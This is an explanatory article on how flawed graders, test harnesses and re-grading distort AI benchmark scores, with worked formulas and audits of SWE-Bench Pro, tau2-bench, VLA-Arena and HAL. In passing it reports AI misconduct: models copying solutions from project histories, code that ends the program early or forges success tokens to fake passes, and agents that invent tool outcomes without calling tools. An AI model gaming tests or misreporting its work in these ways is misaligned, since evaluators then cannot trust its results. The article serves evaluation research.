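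Let p be the true share of successful attacks and q the share that the grader reports. The grader catches a share Se of the successes, which contributes p × Se to q. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the failures, which contributes (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). Together,

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1), and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

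Suppose that an evaluator runs 1,000 attacks, that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and that it reports a success rate of 12%. The true rate is then

p = (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.85 ≈ 2.4%

About 24 attacks succeeded. The grader marked 120 as successful, including 22 of those 24 and 98 that had failed. The reported success rate is therefore five times the true rate, even though 90% of the verdicts are right. The same grader would distort the reported rate much less if the true rate were higher.

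| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 2.4% | 12% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 100% | 95% |

Specificity matters most when the true rate of harmful responses is low, because the grader then has many harmless responses it could mislabel as harmful. Safety tests often report low rates, so even a small flaw in specificity can mean that most of the reported harm is false positives. Poor sensitivity, by contrast, makes a model look safer than it is. A grader with perfect specificity and 50% sensitivity would report half the true rate.

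The correction adjusts the overall rate, not the individual verdicts, so it can't be used to identify which 22 of the 120 flagged attacks were real. It also needs precise inputs. If the specificity is 88%, a reported rate of 12% implies a true rate of zero, but if the specificity is 92%, the true rate is 4.6%. To estimate a specificity near 90% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, someone would have to label about 860 failed attacks by hand.

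Those attacks must also resemble the ones in the run. An evaluator who measures specificity on short, blunt refusals can't assume the same figure for long replies that start to help and then decline. A mismatch sometimes produces an impossible estimate, such as the negative rate the formula would give if the grader in the example had reported 8%. If Se + Sp equals 1, the grader flags successes and failures at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about p and the formula divides by zero.

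### Test suites that reject good work

Software tests can be far from correct as graders, even though they seem like the most objective option because they run the code. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, shows this for SWE-Bench Pro, which gives a model a software project and a description of a change to make, then runs hidden tests on the result. Its tasks, 731 of which are public, come from past changes to real projects.

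An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then checked those 286. In one, AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex inspected the project, ran tests and studied the failed attempts, several times per task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers looked at each task and formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

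Most of the faults cause correct work to be rejected. Some tests require implementation details that the task description never mentions. Some descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and others direct the model toward behavior that fails the tests. These faults usually occur because a project's developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the task description doesn't include. Incorrect work can pass when the tests check only part of the requested feature. The agents identified such incomplete testing as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%.

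The 30% figure could be too low or too high. Nobody closely reviewed the other 445 tasks, and the filter may be less likely to flag a test that wrongly passes everything than one that fails every model. But the reviewers saw only flagged tasks, which might have inclined them to find fault.

The audit gives reason to doubt high scores as well as low ones. The pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best model failed only 19.7% of the tasks. The engineers labeled 24.7% of tasks as broken in some way other than having tests that check too little. The best model must therefore have passed at least 5% of the tasks even though they required something unstated or contrary to the description. It could have guessed what the tests required or known the original code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*,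 the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, and the company withdrew that recommendation with the audit.

### A normal exit is not a pass

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) grades models' answers to 421 short Python problems and describes how a harness can record a pass without running a single test. For 164 of the problems, from a set called HumanEval, the tests sit inside a function named `check`, so they run only if that function is called.

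1. The harness writes a file containing the problem, the model's code and the definition of `check`.
2. Python runs the file. If a test fails, the program stops with an error.
3. If the file never calls `check`, Python reads the definition without carrying out the tests, reaches the end of the file and exits normally.
4. The harness treats a normal exit as a pass.

An earlier scorer in the same project could make this mistake. A model's code can also cause it by ending the program before the tests begin. In both cases, a normal exit shows only that nothing raised an error.

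Fetanat's "hardened" harness requires the program to produce a success token after the tests finish, and counts a normal exit without the token as a failure. Before the model's code runs, the harness also saves the function that writes the result, which makes it harder for that code to fake a pass. The harness passed all 421 reference solutions and failed every bad program that Fetanat tried, including some that forged the token. Fetanat cautions that these measures would not stop code designed to attack the harness.

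Even this harness can't make up for a vague task. The other 257 problems, from a set called MBPP, have tests that call a function by name, but the prompts don't give the name, so a model that picks a different one fails. With the original prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved 12.5% of these problems at least once in 128 attempts. In a separate run with the names supplied, it solved 79.4%, so the missing names had hidden most of the model's ability. OpenAI's reviewers also found prompts with missing details in SWE-Bench Pro.

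### Keyword graders

Keyword graders cost almost nothing to run and always score the same text the same way, but they match wording rather than meaning. A classifier that detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" would count "I can't stress enough how dangerous this is, but here are the steps" as a refusal. It would miss the refusal in "That could get someone killed, so let's look at safer options".

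Gringras used a model judge to grade open-ended replies in a scaffold study, and found that a keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. This comparison depends on the model judge being the better grader, which is a reasonable assumption when the question is about meaning, though the judge can also be wrong.

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, and does better than chance, its errors shrink the difference between two groups but can't reverse it. A classifier that reverses a finding must therefore have different error rates in different groups, at least relative to the judge. This is plausible for keyword classifiers, since models and scaffolds differ in how they phrase a refusal.

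In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, Shanto and Ramanan (2026) found a keyword grader making this kind of error. They built an AI agent that helps people obtain zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation on private data was correct without revealing the data. The agent uses tools to submit a job, check its status and download the proof. One of their measures was faithfulness, meaning whether the agent's reply reflects what the tools returned.

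The original faithfulness grader compared each reply with the first tool's output alone and ignored negation. In one configuration, it gave Qwen 3 32B a score of 83.8%, against 93.8% for Llama 3 8B and 94.7% for a Mistral model. Shanto and Ramanan then read all 47 of the Qwen replies it had flagged:

- 32 were honest reports of an error that happened to contain the word "submitted";
- 8 described a successful recovery after an error;
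- 4 repeated a stored job status;
- 3 left out the job's identification number.

Qwen reported its errors honestly and never claimed a success that had not happened, although the original grader had made it look the least faithful of the three models. A corrected grader, which handles negation and reads all the tool outputs, gave Qwen 100%.

The corrected grader matched the researchers' own labels on 150 of 151 replies. All 151 came from the set that the old grader had flagged, so the result shows that the corrected grader clears false alarms, but it is weaker evidence that the grader catches false claims. The 100% figure also depends on a lenient reading of the four replies in which the agent presented a stored status as current after a live check had failed, ignoring the tool's warning that the status might be out of date.

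Keyword matching caused the opposite error in another measure from the same study. A program judged whether the agent had completed a task by checking its reply for expected and forbidden words. In seven replies, a model had called no tool and invented the outcome, but five of them passed because they contained words such as "download" and "proof". The program also credited Mistral with finishing the whole process in all five runs, although Mistral had said it lacked the tools to verify a proof. For that process, Shanto and Ramanan switched to checking which tools the agent had called.

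The paper's main result still relies on the keyword check. Qwen's task completion rose from 70.2% with the most basic design to 93.0% with the final one. Most of that gain came from changes that fixed real errors in the tool calls, which brought completion to 90.3%. The last step replaced the model's own wording with fixed templates and raised completion by 2.7 points for Qwen, 7.9 for Mistral and 10.0 for Llama. Some of that increase might only mean that a template reliably contains the expected words.

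### A judge that approved code Python could not run

A model judge can distinguish an honest error report from a false claim of success, but it also makes mistakes. Fetanat ran the code and also had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, grade it. The judge was given the problem, the reference solution and the answer, and had to reply with only 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

The study compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two further-trained versions. When Fetanat downloaded those versions and generated new answers, most of their code was now invalid, usually because of an extra closing bracket. For the version trained on a model judge's feedback, the share of answers with invalid syntax rose from 0.4% in the original run to 66.9%. Fetanat could not establish the cause. The share of problems on which the judge approved at least one of 32 answers fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

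The table shows that version, labeled "damaged", next to the original model. Each score is the share of problems with at least one accepted answer in the stated number of attempts.

| Measure | Original model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with valid syntax | 99.6% | 33.1% |
| Judge, 1 attempt | 84.1% | 68.1% |
| Tests, 1 attempt | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| Judge, 128 attempts | 97.2% | 96.4% |
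| Judge plus syntax check, 128 attempts | 97.2% | 66.5% |
| Tests, 128 attempts | 44.2% | 28.3% |

The judge approved 60.6% of the damaged model's invalid answers. Python can't run any of them, so the judge's specificity on this group was only 39.4%. It approved 83.4% of valid code, so it could partly distinguish valid from invalid answers. When Fetanat inserted one extra bracket into the original model's answers, the judge's approval rate fell from 84.1% to 60.2%. Like the judges that gave credit for empty output, this one approved answers that could not be correct, apparently because they looked roughly right.

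False approvals inflate scores much more when a problem counts as solved if any one of many attempts is approved. If a judge wrongly approves a share f of bad answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of k bad answers is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f at 1% and k at 128, that chance is about 72%, so a model that solved no problems would score about 72%.

The gap between 96.4% and 28.3% overstates the judge's errors, because the tests wrongly fail correct answers that use an unexpected function name. The 39.4% result for invalid syntax doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a single older-generation judge that had no room to reason before answering, so it may not be typical of current judges. Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers with valid syntax beside any judge's score, and that share alone would have revealed the damage here.

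### What a clean audit rules out

The judge in the cybersecurity audit did far better. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and it issued 486,620 verdicts. They checked 80 of these, ten chosen at random from each benchmark, and found all 80 correct.

A perfect sample still leaves room for errors. If the judge errs at rate e, the chance of finding no errors in 80 random verdicts is (1 − e)^80. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3.7%:

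(1 − 0.037)^80 ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the sample rules out error rates above about 3.7%. A judge with an error rate of 2% would pass the same audit about one time in five. Across all the verdicts, an error rate of 3.7% would mean about 18,000 errors. After n checks without an error, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 error-free checks.

The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for parts of the sample. Only 16 of the 80 verdicts were on open-ended answers, and 16 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. For a single benchmark, with ten verdicts, the limit is 26%.

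A random sample may also contain too few examples of one class to measure both sensitivity and specificity. In the invented test with 1,000 attacks, a random sample of 80 would include about two successful attacks, too few to measure sensitivity. An evaluator has to look for more examples of the rare class and label enough examples of both classes.

The 120 difficult verdicts mentioned earlier came from cases in which the judge either found no final answer or disagreed with a pattern-matching extractor. Two people labeled each one independently. The judge was right in 113 of them, or 94.2% (95% confidence interval: 88.4% to 97.1%). In the other seven, it either credited an answer that the model had never settled on or missed an answer in garbled output.

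The 94.2% covers only hard cases, which made up roughly a tenth of all verdicts, so it does not estimate the judge's overall accuracy. If the judge erred on 5.8% of hard cases and on nothing else, its overall error rate would be about 0.6%, which is consistent with finding no errors in the random sample. The 0.6% is rough because the researchers took 60 verdicts from each of the two groups, although one group was about 29 times as large as the other.

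The third check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's re-grading, covered the most verdicts, and the 99.6% agreement reported earlier is based on 437,508 of them. GPT-5.4 showed little bias toward its own answers, which scored only 0.22 points higher when it graded them itself.

The agreement rate sets a minimum for the judges' average error rate but no maximum. When they disagree on a right-or-wrong verdict, one of them must be mistaken, so disagreement on 0.4% of verdicts means that their error rates average at least 0.2%. But they would also agree 99.6% of the time if both were wrong on the same 5% of answers and they differed on another 0.4%. Shared errors are plausible because both judges use the same instructions and reference answers, and because models tend to make the same mistakes, as the MMStar results showed.

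A second judge is still good at finding errors that only the first one makes. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 overall but 0.73 on one task in SECURE, the benchmark on industrial systems. Berriche and colleagues traced the difference to GPT-5.4's instructions, which confused true-or-false answers with letter answers, and they corrected the verdicts before computing any scores. The fault had not shown up in the random sample of 80, and it would have been hard to see from the overall agreement of 99.6%.

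### When the grader errs more in one group

Many evaluations compare two models or two prompts, and a grader with high overall accuracy can still get the comparison badly wrong. Suppose models A and B each comply with 10% of harmful requests. The grader catches 95% of the harmful replies from both. It wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless replies, which are short, and 12% of B's, which discuss the danger at length. The measured compliance rates are then 11.3% for A and 20.3% for B. The nine-point difference comes entirely from the grader's errors, even though 93% of its verdicts across the two models are correct.

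The general rule follows from the formula for q. The grader's bias in a group is the reported rate minus the true one:

b = (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) − p × (1 − Se)

The error in the difference between two groups is the difference between their biases. In the example, the bias b is 1.3 points for A and 10.3 points for B. If the grader had the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) for both models, the reported gap would equal the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, so the models would stay in the correct order.

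Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer on six models' replies to 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. In some conditions, a follow-up message pressured the model, for instance by insisting that the film was real. The scorer marked whether each reply made a specific unsupported claim, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for ambiguous ones. Another language model, Mistral Large 3, labeled samples of the replies as a reference.

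In a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer agreed with the reference 92% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive verdicts that are right.) But its false alarm rate was 2.6% in one condition (1 of 38 replies) and 33.3% in another (7 of 21). A statistical test could not rule out that the underlying rates were equal in all six conditions.

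Crayton therefore also compared the scorer with the reference on matched cases, using 300 model-question pairs, each under several follow-up messages. The figures below are percentage-point differences in the rate of unsupported claims.

| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge vs. a neutral request to reconsider | +9.3 | +2.3 |
| Also insisting that the thing exists vs. the neutral request | +11.3 | +7.0 |
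| Also insisting that the thing exists vs. telling the model to assume it does | −16.3 | −16.7 |

The scorer overstated the difference in the first row by 7.0 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8), and the remaining 2.3 points could easily be chance. The other two differences kept their direction, and the third barely changed. The overall F1 did not indicate which comparison would fail.

The study's main weakness is that its reference is also a model. A second model gave the same 2.3 points for the first comparison, which is some support, but two models can share an error and no human labeled any replies. The study shows that the scorer and the reference disagree more in some conditions than in others, but showing that the reference is right would require human labels.

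Crayton also tried the correction for sensitivity and specificity that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. For the second comparison, the correction changed the scorer's estimate from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the reference gave 7.0. The interval around the corrected estimate ran from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to support any conclusion. The specificity estimates came from only 25 replies in one condition and 28 in the other. Crayton calculated that detecting a gap of about 30 points between two groups' false-alarm rates requires about 20 negative replies per group, and a gap of 10 points requires about 292. When resources allow, labeling the same cases under both conditions is a more direct test.

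The scorer's F1 also depended on the audit sample. It was 0.669 instead of 0.916 on a second sample of 550 replies, chosen to include many difficult ones. Someone who saw only the lower figure might have discarded a scorer that was adequate for two of the three comparisons.

### Model judges beside human graders

People also make grading errors, especially non-experts, so a fair assessment of model judges has to compare them with the human graders an evaluator could hire. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, made this comparison on open-ended answers that experts had already scored. It measured a grader's error as the average distance between the grader's scores and the experts' scores, expressed as a fraction of the scoring scale.

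The best automated method, which was also the simplest, put the whole scoring guide and the answer into one prompt. With this method, GPT-4.1's error on student essays was 3 points lower than that of nonexpert human graders, a statistically significant difference. Its error on specialized biology questions was 1.5 points lower, which was not significant. It also cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

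This is good evidence that a model judge can be a sensible choice, though each comparison involved only three nonexperts. In biology, matching them is a modest standard because they had taken at most introductory college courses. An average distance also combines errors in both directions, so it does not show whether a grader has the high specificity needed when a test's true rate is low.

More elaborate methods often did worse. On HarmBench, which tests whether models carry out harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the simple prompt, 43.6% after a model rewrote the scoring guide in more detail, and 46.9% after a program tuned the prompt on artificial examples. But on the student essays, the rewritten guide made almost no difference.

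The same model can grade well or very poorly depending on its instructions, and instructions that work on one benchmark can fail on another. An error rate measured for one combination of model, prompt and task therefore doesn't carry over to others. Dev and colleagues encourage benchmark developers to validate their graders against experts in the field before using them.

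## What happens to published scores when the grader changes or is found wrong

Even a carefully validated grader can change. Benchmark maintainers correct answer keys, rewrite tests and replace model judges, while scores from the old grader often stay on the leaderboard. Liu points out that a model submitted in February and one submitted in July may have been graded by different code, yet the leaderboard lists their scores in the same column.

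### Why re-grading is a new measurement

A score depends on the model's stored outputs o, the version of the grading code g, and the version of the task data t, which includes the reference answers and the criteria for success:

score = R(o, g, t)

Re-grading keeps o fixed and changes g, t or both. It costs much less than running the model again, and benchmark maintainers offer it as a way to keep old results comparable with new ones. But re-grading is a new measurement and can introduce new errors, because the new code has to interpret a file that older code wrote.

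The choice of g and t can substantially change scores and rankings. Masters and colleagues re-graded fixed outputs from MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, under two definitions of a pass and got pass rates of 34.2% and 13.3%. On TAU-bench, switching graders reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

If the grader is a model, its version is part of g. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced the judge Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a pipeline that selects the top 30% of proposals, and changed nothing else. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selected set changed. The pipeline kept producing scores, but they barely distinguished one proposal from another. Rescaling could not have fixed this, because it can't separate proposals with the same score.

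Keeping the same judge version prevents such changes but doesn't make the verdicts fully repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two adjacent versions of Claude Sonnet as judges and found that rankings varied between re-runs with either version.

Re-grading also can't update a result if the instructions have changed. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks in a command-line terminal. In version 2.0, the tests for one database task required the agent to leave the database file byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't mention this requirement. Version 2.1 added it to the instructions (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). An agent that altered the file under 2.0 might have left it alone if told to, so only a new run can show how it does on 2.1.

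### Three re-grades of tau2-bench

Liu re-graded public results from tau2-bench, a successor to TAU-bench that covers several kinds of customer service. Liu installed four builds of the benchmark and varied the grading code and the task data separately to tell which one changed the scores. As a check, Liu re-graded Claude Opus 4.5 on the banking tasks and got 0.2474, matching the official 24.74%.

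The banking re-grade, in release 1.0.1, was the best handled. The developers warned in the changelog that banking scores before and after the release were not comparable. They expected the fixes only to raise scores, except that one corrected reference value could turn a pass into a fail. Liu found no pass that became a fail, and traced all of the change in scores to the grading code.

The fixes still changed the ranking. The leaderboard's 17 submissions form 136 pairs, and four of those pairs reversed. Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Corrections that only raise scores can change the ranking because they don't help every model equally. Suppose the old grader passes 22 of model A's answers and 20 of model B's, but wrongly rejects another four of B's. Once the maintainers fix it, B leads by 24 to 22.

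The developers gave no such warning for the airline tasks. Release 1.0.0 substantively changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks but left the database and the airline's policy unchanged. The changelog listed the task fixes but did not mention comparability. When Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, announced an expanded version, it presented fixes from the community as an improvement in accuracy. The fixes may well have improved accuracy, but scores from a more accurate grader are still not comparable with the old ones.

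Liu applied the new airline criteria to four older result files. Of 800 verdicts, 77 changed, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. These changes partly cancelled out in the models' total scores, which moved by only −7 to +2.5 points, but that was enough to reverse the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If every task contributed equally to the 800 verdicts, 224 of them came from the 14 revised tasks, and about a third of those changed.

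The telecom re-grade went wrong because the new code misread old files. In tau2-bench, both the agent and the simulated customer can have tools. There is also a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and operates the customer's tools itself. To re-grade a conversation, the benchmark rebuilds the environment and replays the recorded tool calls in it. In four files, this led to a false score as follows:

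1. The re-grading command decides whether a file comes from solo mode by comparing the agent's name with a single expected name.
2. The four files name a closely related solo agent, `llm_agent_solo_gt`. The comparison fails, so the command treats them as ordinary conversations.
3. It therefore builds the replay environment without the customer's tools.
4. Each recorded call to one of those tools returns a "not found" message and changes nothing.
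5. Release 1.0.1 had made replays lenient, so the command prints a warning for each such call and continues.
6. The grader examines an environment that never received the customer-side changes, and fails conversations that had originally passed.
7. The command prints a pass rate.

The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A companion file with the expected agent name kept its recorded score, which is strong evidence that the name check caused the drop. The command printed warnings that hinted at the problem but raised no error, and anyone who kept only the final score would have lost the warnings. The replay was lenient for a good reason, to keep old files gradable after a tool changes, but this also let the command grade a replay in which an entire set of tools was missing.

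### A "non-breaking" fix to a safety leaderboard

VLA-Arena ranks models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its leaderboard lists each model's success rate and its average safety cost, which rises when, for example, the robot hits an obstacle or knocks something over. Readers take a lower cost to mean a safer model.

In July 2026 the maintainers rewrote the evaluator and labeled the revision a "non-breaking change". Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, scored the same recorded runs with both versions and shows that the revision reversed the order of two models on one set of tasks. The old evaluator compared objects with the wrong starting positions, so it recorded falls even when the robot never moved. It penalized falls only if the robot completed its task, so the more often a model succeeded, the more often it received this false penalty.

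| Model | Success rate | Safety cost, old evaluator | Safety cost, new evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 89.4% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 36.0% | 3.9 | 15.3 |

Removing the penalty for falls almost eliminates the gap between the models under the old evaluator. Jiang does not treat the new order as a safety ranking either, because the new evaluator's penalties depend heavily on how often a model fails.

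The leaderboard doesn't list which version of the evaluator produced each entry, so Jiang had to infer it. On one group of tasks, a flaw in the old evaluator makes the safety cost exactly ten times the success rate. Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 fit this pattern. The fit makes those entries suspect but doesn't prove that the old evaluator produced them. The maintainers have not re-scored them, and the installable package still contained the old code in November 2026.

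### What followed the reports

Liu reported three faults to the maintainers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) on September 3, 2026: the ungraded episodes, the grader's actions in the agents' records, and a cost column that counted some model calls twice. On October 7 a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. The team had also added notices to the site, dated October 5, that include the lower-bound label and the advice on reference actions mentioned earlier, and a warning that some listed costs are too high.

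The maintainers responded in less than five weeks, although they had already archived the project's code repository in July. But they did not change the archived numbers or the trajectories, and as of November 3 they had not recalculated the costs. On HAL's front page in mid-November, Kapoor and colleagues still listed the Generalist with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56% on the airline test. They did not mention the faults there or say that the score was a lower bound.

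HAL has corrected other results more visibly. The team removed a third scaffold's results in December 2025 because its demonstrations contained test questions, according to the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*. For CORE-Bench, a test of scientific programming, the front page shows Claude Opus 4.5's automatic score of 77.8% beside the 95.5% it received after manual grading. When a corrected score is available, showing both numbers seems the best of these approaches, because readers can recognize the figure that older papers cite and see what replaced it.

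As of November 3, neither the TAU-bench nor the tau2-bench maintainers had replied to Liu's reports. A community member had written a fix for the telecom name check, but the maintainers had not adopted it.

A retraction can also leave old scores uncorrected. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it did not publish its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't recompute old scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset.

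### Labels, tables and thresholds

Liu's first proposal is to name the grading code and task-data version beside every score. Jiang would add the simulator version, the starting conditions and the random seeds. With these labels, readers would not have had to guess the source of VLA-Arena's numbers from an arithmetic pattern. *ROSE* (2026), a metric for programs that turn questions into database queries, has a subscript in its name that identifies the judge. The subscript "o3-2504" means that the judge is OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025. When the default judge changes, old scores keep their label and new ones get a new label. A new judge can become the default only if it agrees with expert verdicts better than the current one on all four measures used.

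A label shows that two scores are not comparable, but not how much the change matters. To show this, Liu recommends publishing a before-and-after table with every re-grade, as tau2-bench did for banking. Liu also recommends having the re-grading command list the verdicts that changed on each task. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release note for version 2.1 similarly charts how pass rates changed on the 28 revised tasks.

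A third check would have caught the telecom error. The re-grading command could count how many replayed tool calls return something different from the original record, and stop if the share is too high. For example, if a conversation contains 20 tool calls and the nine to the customer's tools fail on replay, 45% of the calls don't match, and a 10% limit would stop the command before it printed a score. A community proposal for tau2-bench reports the number of mismatches and offers such a limit as an option. An optional limit probably won't help users who don't know they need it, so a default limit that users can override would be safer. The check wouldn't help with changes like the airline one, where the new criteria can change a verdict even if every step of the replay matches.

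When versions differ too much to compare, maintainers can keep their results in separate tables. Tau2-bench does this for its 1.x and 2.0 releases, with a warning not to compare them. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboards* page ties each table to a named version of the dataset, and HAL now has separate pages for the original airline test and a version without its problematic tasks. But a new table starts with few entries, and older models may never appear in it unless someone pays to rerun them.

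For archives already in circulation, Liu proposes adding a machine-readable list of corrections to the dataset. It would name the known errors, the affected records and the rule for correcting each error. Neither HAL's notices nor such a list can reach someone who downloaded the trajectories in August, but the list would reach anyone who copies the dataset later, including people who never visit the website.

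The results file needs a version number too. Gilda and Gilda, whose harness recorded failures as successes, revised its output format 13 times in five weeks, usually because a later analysis needed information that the old format lacked. They warn that without version numbers, analysis scripts silently compare scores from incompatible formats. For example, in one version "score" might mean the share of all tasks solved, and in another the share of graded tasks solved. Thirteen revisions may not be typical, even for a new project, but adding a version number takes almost no work.

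### The comparisons that survive

Liu concedes that leaderboards remain usable as rough guides, because none of the faults found in the audit changes which generation of models is stronger. Results from before and after the repair of Terminal-Bench support this. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1, which differ in nearly a third of their tasks. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979). No agent moved more than three places, although scores changed by as much as 12 points. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the agents were run separately on each version.

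The damage is greater for comparisons between close competitors, such as the two airline models that changed places. It also affects comparisons between scaffolds, as with HAL's 13-point gap, and comparisons of cost when only some rows are doubled. Comparisons over time are affected too. If a developer tests last year's agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and this year's on 2.1, several points of apparent improvement could come from repairs to the benchmark. A stable ranking also doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a model scores above a fixed limit, because a 12-point shift can move a model across the limit without changing its rank.

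Broad comparisons don't always hold when a grader is corrected, however. On VLA-Arena, the old evaluator gave a higher safety cost to a model that succeeded more than twice as often as its rival, and the new one reversed the order by a wide margin. The telecom error would have made a nearly perfect result look like a very weak agent's. A high rank correlation on one benchmark is therefore limited evidence about another. The Terminal-Bench repairs covered 28 tasks with different faults, while VLA-Arena's evaluator applied the same false penalty each time a robot succeeded on an affected task.

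## How to test a harness before relying on its scores

Testing the harness first with an answer whose score was already known would have revealed several of the faults described so far. No single test can show that a harness is free of faults, because each detects some kinds of fault and misses others. The table lists six tests in a sensible order, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

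| Test | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls with known scores | Broken extraction, comparison or averaging; credit for doing nothing | Replies unlike any in the control set |
| 2. Injected failures | Error messages, cut-off replies and failed judge calls that the harness grades | Failures nobody thought to inject |
| 3. Deliberate faults in the grader | Gaps in the first two tests | Faults unlike the deliberate ones |
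| 4. Staged runs with the real model | Settings that don't suit a model or its hosting service | Rare faults, and faults that leave normal-looking records |
| 5. Reading prompts and replies | Missing text in prompts, misread answers, odd shortcuts | Cases outside the sample |
| 6. Recomputing from raw records | Errors in totals, costs and logs | Errors in the raw records themselves |

### Controls with known scores

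A known-answer control is an input with a known correct score, used to test the harness. The easiest way to run one is to replace the model with a stub, a small program that returns prepared replies. The prompts, extractor, grader and averaging stay the same as in the real run.

The evaluator should work out the expected score of each control before running it. Reference answers should score 100% and empty answers 0%. A stub that always answers C should score exactly the share of questions whose reference answer is C. If every question has one correct letter out of four, the scores of four such stubs, one for each letter, should add up to 100%.

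Random answers to four-option questions should average 25%, but individual runs vary by chance. With n questions, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), so about 95% of random runs on 200 questions score between 19% and 31%. A moderate fault could leave the score within that range, so constant answers are a more sensitive test.

In an agent benchmark, an agent that does nothing is the equivalent of an empty answer. It should fail every task that requires a change. On TAU-bench it can pass some read-only tasks, and anyone who worked out its expected score before running a model would discover that weakness.

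The control set should also include near misses. If the reference answer is 50, then 150 and 500 must fail, while any accepted alternative, such as "50.0", must pass.

In the second test, the same stub imitates failures by returning a service error, then a reply that stops halfway through a sentence. If a model judge grades the answers, a second stub returns a judge's reply with no verdict, such as "Looks mostly fine to me". The harness must flag each failure with its cause and not grade it as a finished answer.

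### One control set, two faults

Suppose a small harness runs a 200-question test with four options per question. The reference answer is A for 40 questions, B for 50, C for 60 and D for 50. The extractor looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If it finds none, it takes the first free-standing capital letter from A to D. An evaluator runs ten controls, with these results:

| Prepared reply | Expected | Observed |
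|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" and the correct letter | 100% | 100% |
| "A common mistake is to pick the oldest one, so it's" and the correct letter | 100% | 20% |
| Always "Answer: A" | 20% | 20% |
| Always "Answer: B", then C, then D (three controls) | 25%, 30%, 25% | 25%, 30%, 25% |
| "Answer:" and a random letter | 19% to 31% | 27% |
| Empty string | 0%, 200 flagged as empty | 0%, 200 flagged as empty |
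| Service error: "A timeout occurred" | No score, 200 flagged as service errors | 20%, none flagged |
| Cut-off reply: "A port that" | No score, 200 flagged as cut off | 20%, none flagged |

The evaluator can locate the fault without reading any code:

1. The first control and the four constant answers score as expected, so the harness loads the reference answers, compares letters and averages verdicts correctly.
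2. All three wrong results are 20%, which is the score for always answering A. The harness probably read an A in every one of those replies.
3. Each of those replies begins with the word "A" and lacks "Answer:", which points to the fallback search.
4. The evaluator opens the extraction records for the three controls and finds 600 A's.

The evaluator changes the fallback so that it ignores a letter followed by another word, then reruns all ten controls. The second control now scores 100%. The service-error control scores 0%, with 200 replies flagged as "unreadable answer". The expected flag was "service error", so the control still fails even though its score looks acceptable. The harness is still storing error messages as the model's replies, a second fault that the fallback fault had hidden. An error message that ended with "in region B" would again be graded as an answer.

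These controls would not catch every extraction fault. On SECURE, for example, Primus-Merged copied out the list of options before answering, and none of the prepared replies does this. Adding hand-scored replies from earlier runs would make the set more realistic.

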